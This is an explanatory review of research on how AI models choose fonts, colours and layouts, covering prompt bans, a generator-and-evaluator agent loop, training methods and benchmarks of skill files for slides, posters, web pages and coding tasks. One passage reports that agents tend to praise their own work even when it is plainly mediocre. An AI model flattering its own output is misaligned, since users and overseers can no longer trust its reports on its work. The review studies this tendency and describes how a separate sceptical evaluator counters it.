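Anthropic did report one failure. A model told to avoid the usual fonts often settled on another, Space Grotesk. The arithmetic of a ban shows how this can happen. Suppose a model chooses among six fonts with these invented probabilities:

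| Chance of each font, in % | Inter | Roboto | Arial | Space Grotesk | Newsreader | Bricolage Grotesque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| First three banned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 20 | 13 |

Banning the overused fonts removed all of them but made the pages more alike. Two pages picked at random have the same font about 50% of the time with the ban, compared with about 40% without it.

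The instructions may also have contributed directly to the habit. Anthropic's fonts-only prompt lists Space Grotesk among its "good, impactful choices", so a model given that prompt would be following its advice by using the font. The company doesn't say which prompt led to the habit.

Its remedy was another instruction. The 400-token text tells the model that it still converges on common choices such as Space Grotesk "across generations", and that it must "think outside the box". Justin Wetch objected to this wording, arguing that a model can't avoid converging across generations when it can't see its other outputs. Each page normally comes from a separate request, which doesn't include the fonts the model chose for earlier pages.

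Variety doesn't require memory, although the objection is correct that the model can't deliberately avoid its earlier choices. A die gives varied results without any record of earlier throws, and a model could in principle spread its probabilities over many fonts. Telling it to be unpredictable is a weak way to get that spread. A script could instead pick a font or colour scheme at random, as one did with character names.

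### New defaults in newer models

Later Claude models default to a different "house style", which Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes as cream backgrounds, serif typefaces such as Georgia, Fraunces and Playfair, and a terracotta or amber accent. The style suits a restaurant or a portfolio but looks odd on a banking dashboard.

Frequency in the training data explains Inter more easily than it explains this style, because most websites aren't cream and terracotta. Later training is a likelier cause. Rajasekaran's recommended fonts in 2025 included Fraunces and Playfair Display, so pages made with that advice could have entered the training data, much as goblin answers did at OpenAI. This is speculation, and both fonts are popular with human designers anyway.

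According to Anthropic, a general instruction such as "don't use cream" tends to make Opus 4.8 switch to another fixed palette. It recommends two alternatives that it says work reliably, but gives no figures to support this.

The first approach is to specify the design. A sample brief for a supplement brand lists five exact shades from pale silver to near-black, a corner radius of 4 pixels, and a square, widely spaced typeface. This works because it leaves the model few choices, but the person writing the brief has to do much of the designing.

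The second is to ask the model for four different visual directions, each with a background colour, an accent colour and a typeface, and have the user pick one before the model builds anything. This avoids Wetch's objection, because the model writes all four in the same text and can make each one different from those before it. Anthropic recommends this method for getting variety from Claude Sonnet 5, which doesn't accept a temperature setting. If there is no user to ask, a script can choose.

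Anthropic has also rewritten the skill. One version, which a public directory lists as *Frontend Design*, warns of three looks that AI-generated pages keep returning to:

- cream with serif type and terracotta
- near-black with one bright green or red accent
- a newspaper layout with thin rules and narrow columns.

A later version, in Tessl's *frontend-design*, lists five. It adds pages divided into identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows, and small decorations used regardless of subject, such as a label in capitals above every heading. It also notes that the terracotta is often close to the accent colour of Anthropic's Claude products.

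Both versions instruct the model to plan before it writes code. The model proposes colours, typefaces and a layout, checks whether it would have produced much the same plan for any similar request, and revises whatever seems generic. Both versions also suggest that the agent keep notes on past designs if it has somewhere to store them. These notes answer Wetch's objection for one person's projects, but they can't stop thousands of other users from getting the same page.

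The growing list suggests that bans on particular looks need constant maintenance. OpenAI has run into the same problem. Its *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for GPT-5.5, tell the model to limit purple gradients, but also palettes dominated by beige and cream, dark blue, or brown and orange. Before finishing, the model has to scan the colours in its code and revise the page if one of these themes dominates. That check is more useful than a general request for originality because the model can read the colours in the code.

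Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 but still includes the 2025 prompt with its warning about Space Grotesk. The guide for Opus 4.8 replaces that prompt with a much shorter one because the model needs less help to avoid the older clichés.

### A critic that uses the page

Better prompts improved Claude's designs, but Anthropic reports in a later post about an engineer's experiments that work on the design skill had reached a limit. The engineer then set up a loop between two agents, a generator that writes the page and an evaluator that criticises it.

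The engineer separated the two jobs because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can easily see that it is mediocre. A separate evaluator also tends to be generous, but making it sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

"Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so the engineer wrote four narrower criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
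- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices, with no stock components or purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** whether the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of headings are sound.
- **Functionality:** whether people can work out what the page does and complete their tasks.

The first two counted for more, since Claude already did well on the others. The engineer also gave the evaluator scored example designs so that its judgements would match the engineer's taste and drift less from round to round.

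Each round had four steps:

1. The generator wrote or revised the page.
2. The evaluator opened it in a browser, moved around it and took screenshots, using a tool called Playwright.
3. The evaluator scored the four criteria and wrote a detailed critique.
4. The generator either refined the design, if the scores were improving, or started again in a different style.

A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take up to four hours. The evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off. Designs generally improved, but the engineer often preferred a design from the middle of a run over the last one. A simple precaution is to save every version and let a person choose.

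In the most striking run, the generator had to build a website for a Dutch art museum. After nine rounds it had a polished dark page, much as the engineer expected. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries. The engineer had not seen a leap like that from a single attempt. But this is one selected example, and visitors looking only for practical information, such as opening hours, might have preferred the ninth version.

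Some of the loop's improvement came from ordinary written instructions. Both agents received the four criteria, so the generator read them before it wrote anything. Even before any feedback from the evaluator, its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made with no prompt.

The wording of the criteria also affected the style in ways the engineer hadn't expected. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look. The phrase was presumably meant to raise the standard, but galleries have a recognisable visual style, which the model seems to have copied. Words about quality can therefore change the style too, and "award-winning" or "premium" might have a similar effect.

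Measuring what the evaluator adds would require comparing final pages made with it to those from a generator that reviews its own work, using the same criteria and number of rounds. Anthropic published no such comparison for design. Its account, written by an engineer about the company's own models, is careful and describes failures as well as successes, but the main judge of the results was the person who built the system.

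The evaluator probably has the same limitation as the design prompt. It can recognise clichés on its list, but if it sees only one project at a time, it can't detect that last week's page had the same layout. A developer could give it screenshots of earlier designs and lower the originality score for close matches.

The loop is also expensive. Anthropic gives no price for the design runs, but it later used a similar system, with a planning agent added, to build whole applications. Building one of these, a video game maker, cost over 20 times as much as with a single agent, although the single agent's version didn't work and the larger system's mostly did. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could already do reliably alone.

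### Training on how the page looks

Training can use similar criticism once to change the model itself, rather than repeating it for every page as a loop does. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to write web code for slides, posters and dashboards. These are similar to web pages but usually fit on one fixed canvas.

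The method also uses an image generator, GPT-Image-2. Image generators can compose attractive pages, but they often get words and numbers wrong. A language model that writes code gets more of the content right but can't see the result as it works. The method therefore takes the content from the written request and uses a generated picture of the page only as a guide to layout and style.

Training had three steps:

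1. The researchers gathered about 18,000 slides, posters, dashboards and web pages by human designers. For designs sampled from this collection, a model wrote a request that specified the content but not the appearance.
2. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples of good code, written by GPT-5.5.
3. They used reinforcement learning on about 8,000 further requests, each with a picture from GPT-Image-2. The model wrote eight versions of each page, and software scored them.

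Each version received up to seven rewards. Programs checked whether the code ran, the required text was there, everything fitted on the canvas, and tables and charts had the right data. They also compared the text positions and the distribution of empty space with those in the picture. For the seventh, a model that can read images answered yes-or-no questions written for that page, and the score was the share that the page passed.

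Adding up the raw rewards would let the ones that vary most drown out the rest. The researchers instead put each reward on a common scale before averaging:

result for a version = average over rewards of (its score − mean score) / standard deviation

Here is an invented case with four versions and two rewards:

| Version | Text | Appearance | Result if added, then scaled | Result if scaled, then averaged |
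|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | +1.21 | +1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.73 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |

C looks as good as B but has errors in its text. If the rewards are added before they are scaled, training pushes the model away from C because the text scores vary more. Scaling each reward separately makes C's good appearance count as much as its bad text. This change alone raised the 8B model's visual score by 5.1 points.

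The visual score comes from a model's answers to about 36 yes-or-no questions per page on content, layout and style. It matched people's choices between two designs 81% of the time. The table gives the scores, out of 100, on 300 new requests.

| Model | Written request only | With a reference picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.2 | 44.7 |
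| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after training | – | 77.4 |

When the models had the same pictures to work from, training raised the small model's score by 31.1 points and the larger model's by 22.4. The small model kept nearly all of its gain without a picture, so it had learned something general about layout.

The pictures also helped models not trained to use them. GPT-5.5 gained 10 points and Claude Opus 4.8 gained nearly 12. People who can't train a model can still generate a picture of the page first and attach it to the request.

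Gao and colleagues also tested different forms of the seventh reward, and the results support the engineer's decision to replace one question about beauty with narrower criteria. Without the seventh reward, the small model's visual score was 68.1. A single overall rating from a model raised it only to 68.9. Questions about particular features of the page raised it to 72.6, and to 75.8 when the researchers first mapped out the page's elements and how they relate.

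In a blind test, people rated the appearance of the trained 32B model's pages about the same as GPT-5.5's. Neither model was close to perfect. A page passed the style questions only if it was ready to publish without further visual work. With reference pictures, the trained model scored 56 on these questions and GPT-5.5 scored 58.

A better-looking page can still be generic. The questions covered one design at a time, so a model that gave every client the same attractive layout could score well. Two of the rewards also gave higher scores to pages that resembled GPT-Image-2's pictures, so training may have replaced the model's usual design choices with the image generator's.

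### Learning from 850 websites

A model can learn particular design techniques from existing sites, rather than a general idea of good design. In *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models studied 850 public websites and wrote 864 short skills, each describing a visual or interactive technique without the site's own content or branding. One technique is an opening scene that changes as the visitor scrolls.

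When a user asks for a website, a model searches the library and adds the most suitable skills, four on average, to the request. Websites on different subjects therefore get different advice, which a fixed list of fonts can't provide, but two people who make the same request may still get the same skills.

The researchers tested this with seven models. For every model, people in blind comparisons preferred the pages made with the skills, by margins of 12 to 34 percentage points. If there were no ties, they chose those pages 56% to 67% of the time. A model judge's scores for aesthetics rose for five models but fell by 1.6 points for Kimi K3 and 1.3 for GLM-5.3. Most changes were small, partly because every model already scored above 91 out of 100.

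The choice of skill matters. When Claude Opus 5 was given four random skills, its aesthetics score fell by 3 points, and its static presentation score on another test fell by more than 15. Finding the right skill is also hard. In a test with requests based on the original websites, Opus 5 ranked the matching skill first only about half the time, though another skill might have suited the request just as well.

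Sun and colleagues then compared supplying skills in the prompt with training on them, the most direct measure here of what training adds to written guidance. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 10,000 websites that a teacher model had built with the skills, but paired each site with only the original request, so the trained model had to use the techniques without reading about them. As a control, they trained another copy on sites that the same teacher had built without skills.

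| Qwen3.8-27B | Aesthetics | Functionality | Functional tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 92.95 | 93.98 | 52.86% |
| Skills in the prompt | 93.97 | 95.50 | 54.40% |
| Trained on sites built without skills | 92.61 | 94.05 | 54.33% |
| Trained on sites built with skills | 94.78 | 93.50 | 53.55% |

Training on the skills gave the best aesthetics score, but only 0.8 points above supplying them in the prompt, and functionality was 2 points lower. The control suggests that the skills, rather than extra training in general, improved the appearance. Such a small gain wouldn't justify a training run for most developers, especially since they can update a library of written skills at any time. Training makes more sense for a company that produces so many pages that searching the library for each one becomes expensive.

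## Thirty published skill files for slides, posters and web pages

The WebViSE experiment put suitable skills directly into the prompt, but people more often install a popular skill and let the agent decide whether to open it. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published skills on slides, posters, web pages, charts and data reports. It measured how often agents used the skills, how good the results were and how much their style varied.

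### Requests built backwards from real material

To get realistic requests, the researchers started from existing material and worked back to a request that fitted it. For web design, they collected sites from design-award and product-listing pages, recorded each site's layout and interactive parts, and had a model write a brief that could have led to it. For slides and posters, they started from public material such as industry reports, which the agent had to turn into slides or a poster. Data reports started from public datasets. For charts, however, models made up both the data and the request. Another model then discarded requests that were incomplete or didn't fit their source, which left 677 tasks.

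The researchers used download counts to choose thirty skills from four public directories: six for slides, eight for web pages, four for posters, six for charts and six for reports. Anthropic's front-end design skill was not among them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, did the tasks in agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main judge and had helped write the tasks. It scored most aspects of the work from 1 to 5, usually from screenshots, and clicked through each website to check that links and menus worked. Its own work came first overall, scoring 4.51 to GPT-5.5's 4.47, so the ranking of models is not very trustworthy. Comparing the same models with and without a skill is more reliable, though the judge could still be biased towards the styles that some skills produce.

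Four language-technology researchers reviewed the judge's scores for a sample of 100 tasks and rated only about 6% of them "unreasonable", the lowest rating. They could see each score and the reason for it, which probably made them more likely to agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 200 outputs, and its scores correlated at 0.86 with the main judge's. That is close agreement, but two models can agree on scores that people wouldn't give.

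### Installed but often unopened

Ying and colleagues installed the relevant skill where each agent program looks for skills, then gave the agent its task without mentioning the skill. In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened the skill file about 48% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 opened it about 20% of the time.

Adding a direct order to use the skill raised the average to 94%. Agents also opened the file sooner, after an average of 3.3 steps instead of 4.4.

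Agents did not always follow the skills they opened. For skills with explicit steps, the researchers had another agent list the steps and compare them with a log of what the first agent did. Even with the direct order, agents skipped some steps and contradicted others.

Installing irrelevant skills makes agents less likely to open the right ones. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, measured this on tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark with checkable answers. Three open models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when no others were installed, but 27.4% when 1,000 irrelevant skills were added. The models could still recognise most of the relevant skills, picking out 73.9% from the same list when choosing was the whole task.

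The problem gets worse when a job needs several skills at once, such as separate files for slide layout, brand colours, tone of voice and charts. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent opens each of four skills 60% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it opens all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Putting everything the job always needs in one file avoids most of that loss.

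Newer models may do better. Lee and colleagues plan 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to test how the wording of descriptions, competing skills and stronger instructions affect the opening rate. They published the plan in November 2026, before they had any results. The tasks are all in software, so the results will be only a rough guide to creative work.

### Whether a closed skill is a mistake

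An agent that ignores a skill may have decided, correctly, that it doesn't need one. Ying and colleagues lean towards this explanation for Claude Opus 4.6, which spent more steps studying the task before it opened a skill. Even under the direct order, it opened skills for charts and reports less than half the time, but skills for slides more than 95% of the time. The skills it tended to skip were also the least useful. Those for charts and reports raised scores by less than 0.04 points on average, while some of the slide skills helped considerably.

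Liu and colleagues found something similar when they added 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of relevant skills that Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, so a strong model can often complete a task without opening the skill file.

Other results suggest that agents are not really judging what they need. In a smaller test on ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The open models then opened 63.9% of the relevant skills, up from 18.6%. The tasks were the same, so the agents needed as much help as before. The descriptions of the irrelevant skills had apparently been distracting them.

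*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Eight models were given problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and medical calculation, first without skills and then with a list of 50 candidate skills that included a suitable one. The models loaded a skill for 36.9% of the problems they had already solved unaided, and for the same share of those they had got wrong. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better, at 34.4% and 40.2%. It was much better at judging relevance, loading a skill 36.6% of the time when the list included a suitable one and 3.6% when it didn't.

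So Opus may have chosen well on the creative tasks, but it would be risky to assume that agents generally do. Whether the model needs help is also the wrong test for opening many style files. A model that can make a poster without help still has to open the company's style file to learn that its posters are always dark green. Not opening a file like that is a failure even if the poster is beautiful.

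The simplest remedy is to name the skill in the request, as the researchers did. A short rule that must always apply is safer in the system prompt. With a large collection of skills, a model could also choose the relevant ones in a separate step before the work begins. When Liu and colleagues tested this on open models with 100 irrelevant skills installed, the share of relevant skills the models opened rose from 53.3% to 73.0%.

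### Better design, weaker content

Ying and colleagues gave the agent the direct order to use the skill in all their quality tests. Merely installing a skill would have a smaller effect. If a skill helps equally whenever an agent opens it, opening it 48% of the time instead of 94% would roughly halve the benefit.

The table gives average scores out of 5. For slides, the content column covers whether the deck includes everything required and stays true to its source. For posters, it covers the quality and completeness of the content. For web pages, it covers whether navigation, interactive parts and displayed data work as required.

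| Task and skill | Overall | Design | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slides, no skill** | 4.04 | 3.20 | 4.54 |
| ppt-master | 4.27 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| anthropics-pptx | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.46 |
| minimax-pptx | 4.09 | 3.47 | 4.40 |
| powerpoint-pptx | 4.03 | 3.25 | 4.47 |
| pptx-manipulation | 4.02 | 3.29 | 4.43 |
| frontend-slides | 3.96 | 3.52 | 4.24 |
| **Posters, no skill** | 3.95 | 3.56 | 4.14 |
| visualize | 4.05 | 3.93 | 4.11 |
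| canvas-design | 3.91 | 3.56 | 4.09 |
| antv-infographic | 3.77 | 3.47 | 3.92 |
| paper-poster | 3.67 | 2.88 | 4.07 |
| **Web pages, no skill** | 4.65 | 4.32 | 4.91 |
| ui-ux-pro-max | 4.67 | 4.41 | 4.88 |
| web-frameworks | 4.63 | 4.31 | 4.88 |
| superdesign | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.84 |

A skill's popularity was a poor predictor of its quality. Three of the six slide skills and one of the four poster skills beat the agents' work without a skill overall. Picking a skill at random from this list would, on average, raise the score by about 0.05 points for slides and lower it by 0.10 for posters.

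Most of the overall differences are also small compared with the variation between tasks. One model's scores on one criterion typically had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for slides and 0.7 for posters. If overall scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a deck made with anthropics-pptx would score higher than a deck made for a different task without a skill about 59% of the time. A poster made with canvas-design would score higher than one made without a skill about 48% of the time.

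Even with 1,000 posters in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.06 points. The 0.04-point difference between canvas-design and no skill could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 0.16-point difference for anthropics-pptx is probably real.

The overall scores also combine two effects that partly cancel out. All six slide skills improved design, with ppt-master adding 0.71 points, a large gain compared with the usual variation. But every slide and poster skill lowered the content score. A skill gives the agent more text to read and more rules to follow, and some rules leave less room for content. For example, frontend-slides limits the number of elements on each slide, so an agent working from a dense report has to leave things out. That skill improved design by 0.32 points but had the lowest overall score of the six.

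Skills helped some models more than others. With the ppt-master skill, Kimi K2.6's slide score rose from about 3.9 to 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 3.7 to 4.3, close to Claude Opus 4.6's score without a skill. GPT-5.3-Codex often did worse with a skill than without one. Good templates can make up for a model's weak design ability, but only if the model can use them.

Web pages left little room for improvement in content. The content score is 4x + 1, where x is the share of tests passed, so the unaided score of 4.91 means that about 98% passed. Design had more room, but the best skill shown in the table improved it by only 0.09 points.

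People comparing pages side by side might notice differences that these scores miss, as they did in the WebViSE experiment. Another benchmark of creative work, *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), uses a model to choose between two outputs. The model judges each pair in both orders, and a changed preference counts as a tie. But its 30 tasks are ones where having the right skill matters a great deal, so they can't show how much a skill helps with an ordinary request.

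### Three to five times the tokens

Using a skill generally took three to five times as many tokens as working without one. This count includes cached text, which is cheaper, so the cost may rise less than the token count. Part of the increase comes from reading the skill. The ppt-master skill, for example, includes 101 layouts, 33 chart templates, 640 icons and 39 reference documents.

Some skills also make the agent work for longer. The paper-poster skill has it write the poster in LaTeX, a typesetting language, then check the result against rules and revise it. The Claude models often went through more than ten extra rounds of revision, and in extreme cases Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly ten times as much as it did without a skill. Even with the extra revision, paper-poster had the lowest poster scores in the table.

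Runs that used more tokens often scored better, so it is harder to tell whether a skill works because its instructions are good or because it makes the agent work longer. A researcher could test this by telling an agent without a skill to keep revising until it had used the same number of tokens, but Ying and colleagues did not run that comparison. A user on the same budget could also make three to five versions without a skill and pick the best.

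### Counting styles with the Vendi score

A skill that makes every poster attractive may also make them all look alike. To measure this, Ying and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different styles a set of outputs effectively contains. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced it, borrowing the idea from ecologists, who count the effective number of species in a habitat. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, the score is 1 when all the items are identical and equals the number of items when they are all completely different. The formula is:

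Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ ln λ)

The λ values come from a table of how similar each item is to every other. They are the table's eigenvalues, after dividing every entry by the number of items, and they always add up to 1. If any two posters are either identical or completely different in style, the λ values are simply each style's share of the posters. Ten posters would then score as follows:

| Ten posters | Vendi score |
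|---|---|
| All in one style | 1 |
| Nine in one style, one in another | 1.4 |
| Five in each of two styles | 2 |
| All in different styles | 10 |

Real posters are partly alike, so the score also counts partial differences. Two posters with a similarity of 0.5, halfway between completely different and identical, score about 1.75.

Ying and colleagues used an image model to measure how similar the outputs were in style. They compared groups of equal size because a larger group can reach a higher score. They report results as changes from the score without a skill, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. For example, a fall of 2.75 would be a major loss from a starting score of 8 but a modest one from 40.

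Scores from other studies can't fill that gap, because they depend on how researchers prepare the images. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 websites made with AI help scored 12.0 on a variant of the measure when the images showed full pages, and 16.3 when the images were cropped to a shallow strip of each page.

### Templates and commands

Ying and colleagues rated each skill from 0 to 5 on two scales to find out what makes a skill narrow the range of styles. One scale is for design material, such as templates, reference documents and design advice. The other is for commands, such as rules with "MUST" or "NEVER" and fixed structures that the agent has to use. They counted these features with a program and converted the counts into ratings by hand.

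| Skill | Design material | Commands | MUST and NEVER rules | Change in Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slides** | | | | |
| minimax-pptx | 2 | 2 | 10 | +2.49 |
| anthropics-pptx | 3 | 2 | 4 | +1.12 |
| powerpoint-pptx | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.27 |
| pptx-manipulation | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| ppt-master | 5 | 5 | 35 | −0.46 |
| frontend-slides | 2 | 5 | 20 | −1.65 |
| **Posters** | | | | |
| antv-infographic | 1 | 2 | Fixed grammar instead | −0.83 |
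| canvas-design | 1 | 5 | 20 | −2.08 |
| visualize | 4 | 5 | 145 | −2.75 |
| paper-poster | 2 | 5 | 36 | −3.07 |

All five skills with the top rating for commands narrowed the range of styles, while four of the other five widened it. Web skills changed the score by at most about 0.02 in either direction, even though ui-ux-pro-max has 54 commands. The web skills may have had little effect on style, or the image model may not be good at telling web pages apart.

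The number of commands doesn't predict the size of the change well, though. minimax-pptx has ten commands and widened the range most, while pptx-manipulation has none and barely changed it. ppt-master has more commands than frontend-slides but narrowed the range much less, possibly because it has 101 layouts, while frontend-slides has 12 preset styles. The content of a command probably matters too. "You MUST include a source for every chart" would leave the style open, but a compulsory page structure, like the one in visualize, makes posters look more alike.

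Ten skills are too few to show that commands cause the narrowing. Among the six slide skills, the correlation between the commands rating and the change in Vendi score is −0.53. With six skills, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a quarter of the time. Adding the poster skills makes the pattern look stronger, but every poster skill narrowed the range, including the one with a low rating for commands, so something else about poster skills could be responsible.

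The skills also differ in author, length, templates and software, any of which could affect style. A better experiment would take one skill, rewrite its commands as suggestions, leave everything else unchanged and run both versions on the same tasks. It would need several models, because a skill's effect on diversity varied a lot between models. The correlation of this effect between models was 0.52 for slides and 0.28 for posters.

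The link between design material and design quality is clearer. For the six slide skills, the correlation between the design-material rating and the design score is 0.99. This correlation is also based on very few skills and on ratings made by hand, and paper-poster doesn't fit the pattern. But the link makes sense, because a model can copy the proportions of a good template more easily than it can work them out from a rule such as "use balanced spacing".

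The slide skills anthropics-pptx and minimax-pptx improved the overall score and widened the range of styles, so a skill author may not have to give up variety to get better slides. Both files contain some design material and few commands. For posters, only visualize improved the overall score, and it considerably narrowed the range of styles.

A company with a house style may want a narrower range so that all its posters look related, and a strict skill may help. A design service with hundreds of unrelated clients needs more variety, and could try a different skill for each job. Ying and colleagues tested this idea by pooling the outputs from all the skills for a given kind of task. The pooled slides were consistently more varied than slides made without a skill. The pooled posters were hardly more varied, if at all, because most of the poster skills kept to a few similar styles.

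## Skill files on tasks with checkable answers

A poster has no single correct answer, so the tests of design skills relied on a model judge. A program can check the results of many other tasks, such as calculating a sales total or writing working code. Skill files greatly raise success rates on some of these tasks and barely change them on others.

### Eighty-seven tasks with and without skills

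*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight domains. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour without AI. Each task came with one or more skills, which had to cover a whole class of problems and could not contain the answer. A run passed only if it met every condition in a test script.

The researchers tried 18 combinations of model and agent program, running each task three times with the skills installed and three times without. The requests never mentioned the skills. With the skills installed, the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). The gain also depended on the agent program. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

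One task was to use records of river flow to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistical methods, and 1.9% of runs passed. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which is the US Geological Survey's standard method, and the functions needed to apply it. With the skill, 68.5% of runs passed.

| Domain | No skills | With skills | Gain in points | Tasks |
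|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 9 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 8 |

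Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where models saw few examples of the right procedure in training. The media tasks seem closest to creative work, but there were only five, and a script checked the output, so the large gain on them is not evidence that skills improve a model's taste.

Agents opened a task's skills in about 73% of runs, compared with 48% in the tests of design skills. Average token use with the skills ranged from 38% lower to 121% higher than without them, while design skills typically multiplied it by three to five.

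A typical public skill would probably help less than the ones tested, because the researchers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills with an average quality rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. An earlier version of the benchmark had 86 tasks in 11 domains, so its figures are not directly comparable with these.

### Long files, model-written files and tasks that got worse

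The longest skill files hardly helped at all.

| Total length of a task's skill files | Tasks | No skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
| Next quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Most of the longer half | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% or so | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

Tasks with four or more skills also gained less (10.1 points) than tasks with one (18.0). Both patterns fit the earlier finding that rules compete more as their number grows. But the long files belonged to different tasks from the short ones, and the longest group had only five tasks. A proper test of length would compare long and short versions of the same skill. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared different presentations of the same skills, with two models. Having a skill made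 the largest difference, while rewriting it had smaller and less stable effects.

Common writing advice does little to help tell good skill files from bad ones. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected 26 common mistakes from online guides and found at least one in more than 99% of 238 popular skill files. They did not test whether these mistakes made agents perform worse.

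Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before a fresh session attempted each task. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill, while the supplied skills had raised the same agents' rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In most of the runs the researchers examined closely, the agent never opened the new skill, and in another case writing the skill used up the session. Bad advice was also part of the reason. One skill required a needless unit conversion that made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000, although the researchers later changed that task's check to accept the converted answer.

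Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with the supplied skills. Each task was run 54 times with skills and 54 times without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, was only four runs and could easily be chance. The researchers' reading of individual runs is more informative. They found that some skills led agents to use a heavier method than the task needed, while others replaced an approach that already worked or required a tool that the agent couldn't debug.

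### Almost no gain in software repositories

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from the skill instead of the task. They took 98 public skills for software work, paired each with a real code repository, and had a model write ten programming tasks for each skill that it should help with. Four combinations of model and agent program did every task with and without the skill, for 3,920 pairs of runs. In the runs with the skill, the request explicitly invoked it, so agents could not overlook it.

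The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. Some of the six significant results may be due to chance, because 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce up to about five by chance alone. But two of the effects are too large and consistent to dismiss. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised the share by 17.7 points, and one for asynchronous programming in Python lowered it by 17.0. Each effect kept the same direction in all four combinations.

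The Viper skill worked because it changed one decision, whether to use the library. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, but only 20 of the 40 without it did, and the other 20 often wrote a fragile substitute.

Another skill worsened results because its template was for the right kind of file but gave the wrong location. The task asked for four files in a folder called "ci". Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the location in the template's first line and failed 14 checks. Han and colleagues therefore recommend compact guidance over templates with fixed paths and values. Design skills are different because the model is often meant to copy a template's proportions.

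SkillsBench probably found a much larger gain because it only included tasks and skills that worked well together. Software was also one of the domains where its skills helped least, and agents that already know the standard procedure have little to learn from a file. But a lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain why so many software skills had little effect. Han and colleagues found 35 skills that had no significant effect even though the unaided agents passed fewer than 80% of the checks, and 20 of those skills changed the share of checks passed by less than two percentage points.

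### Which agent, which skill and what it remembers

The same skill can help one agent and hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three agent programs. The supplied skills raised average pass rates by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 tasks they helped some of the nine model-program combinations and hurt others. With only three runs per condition, some of those reversals must be chance.

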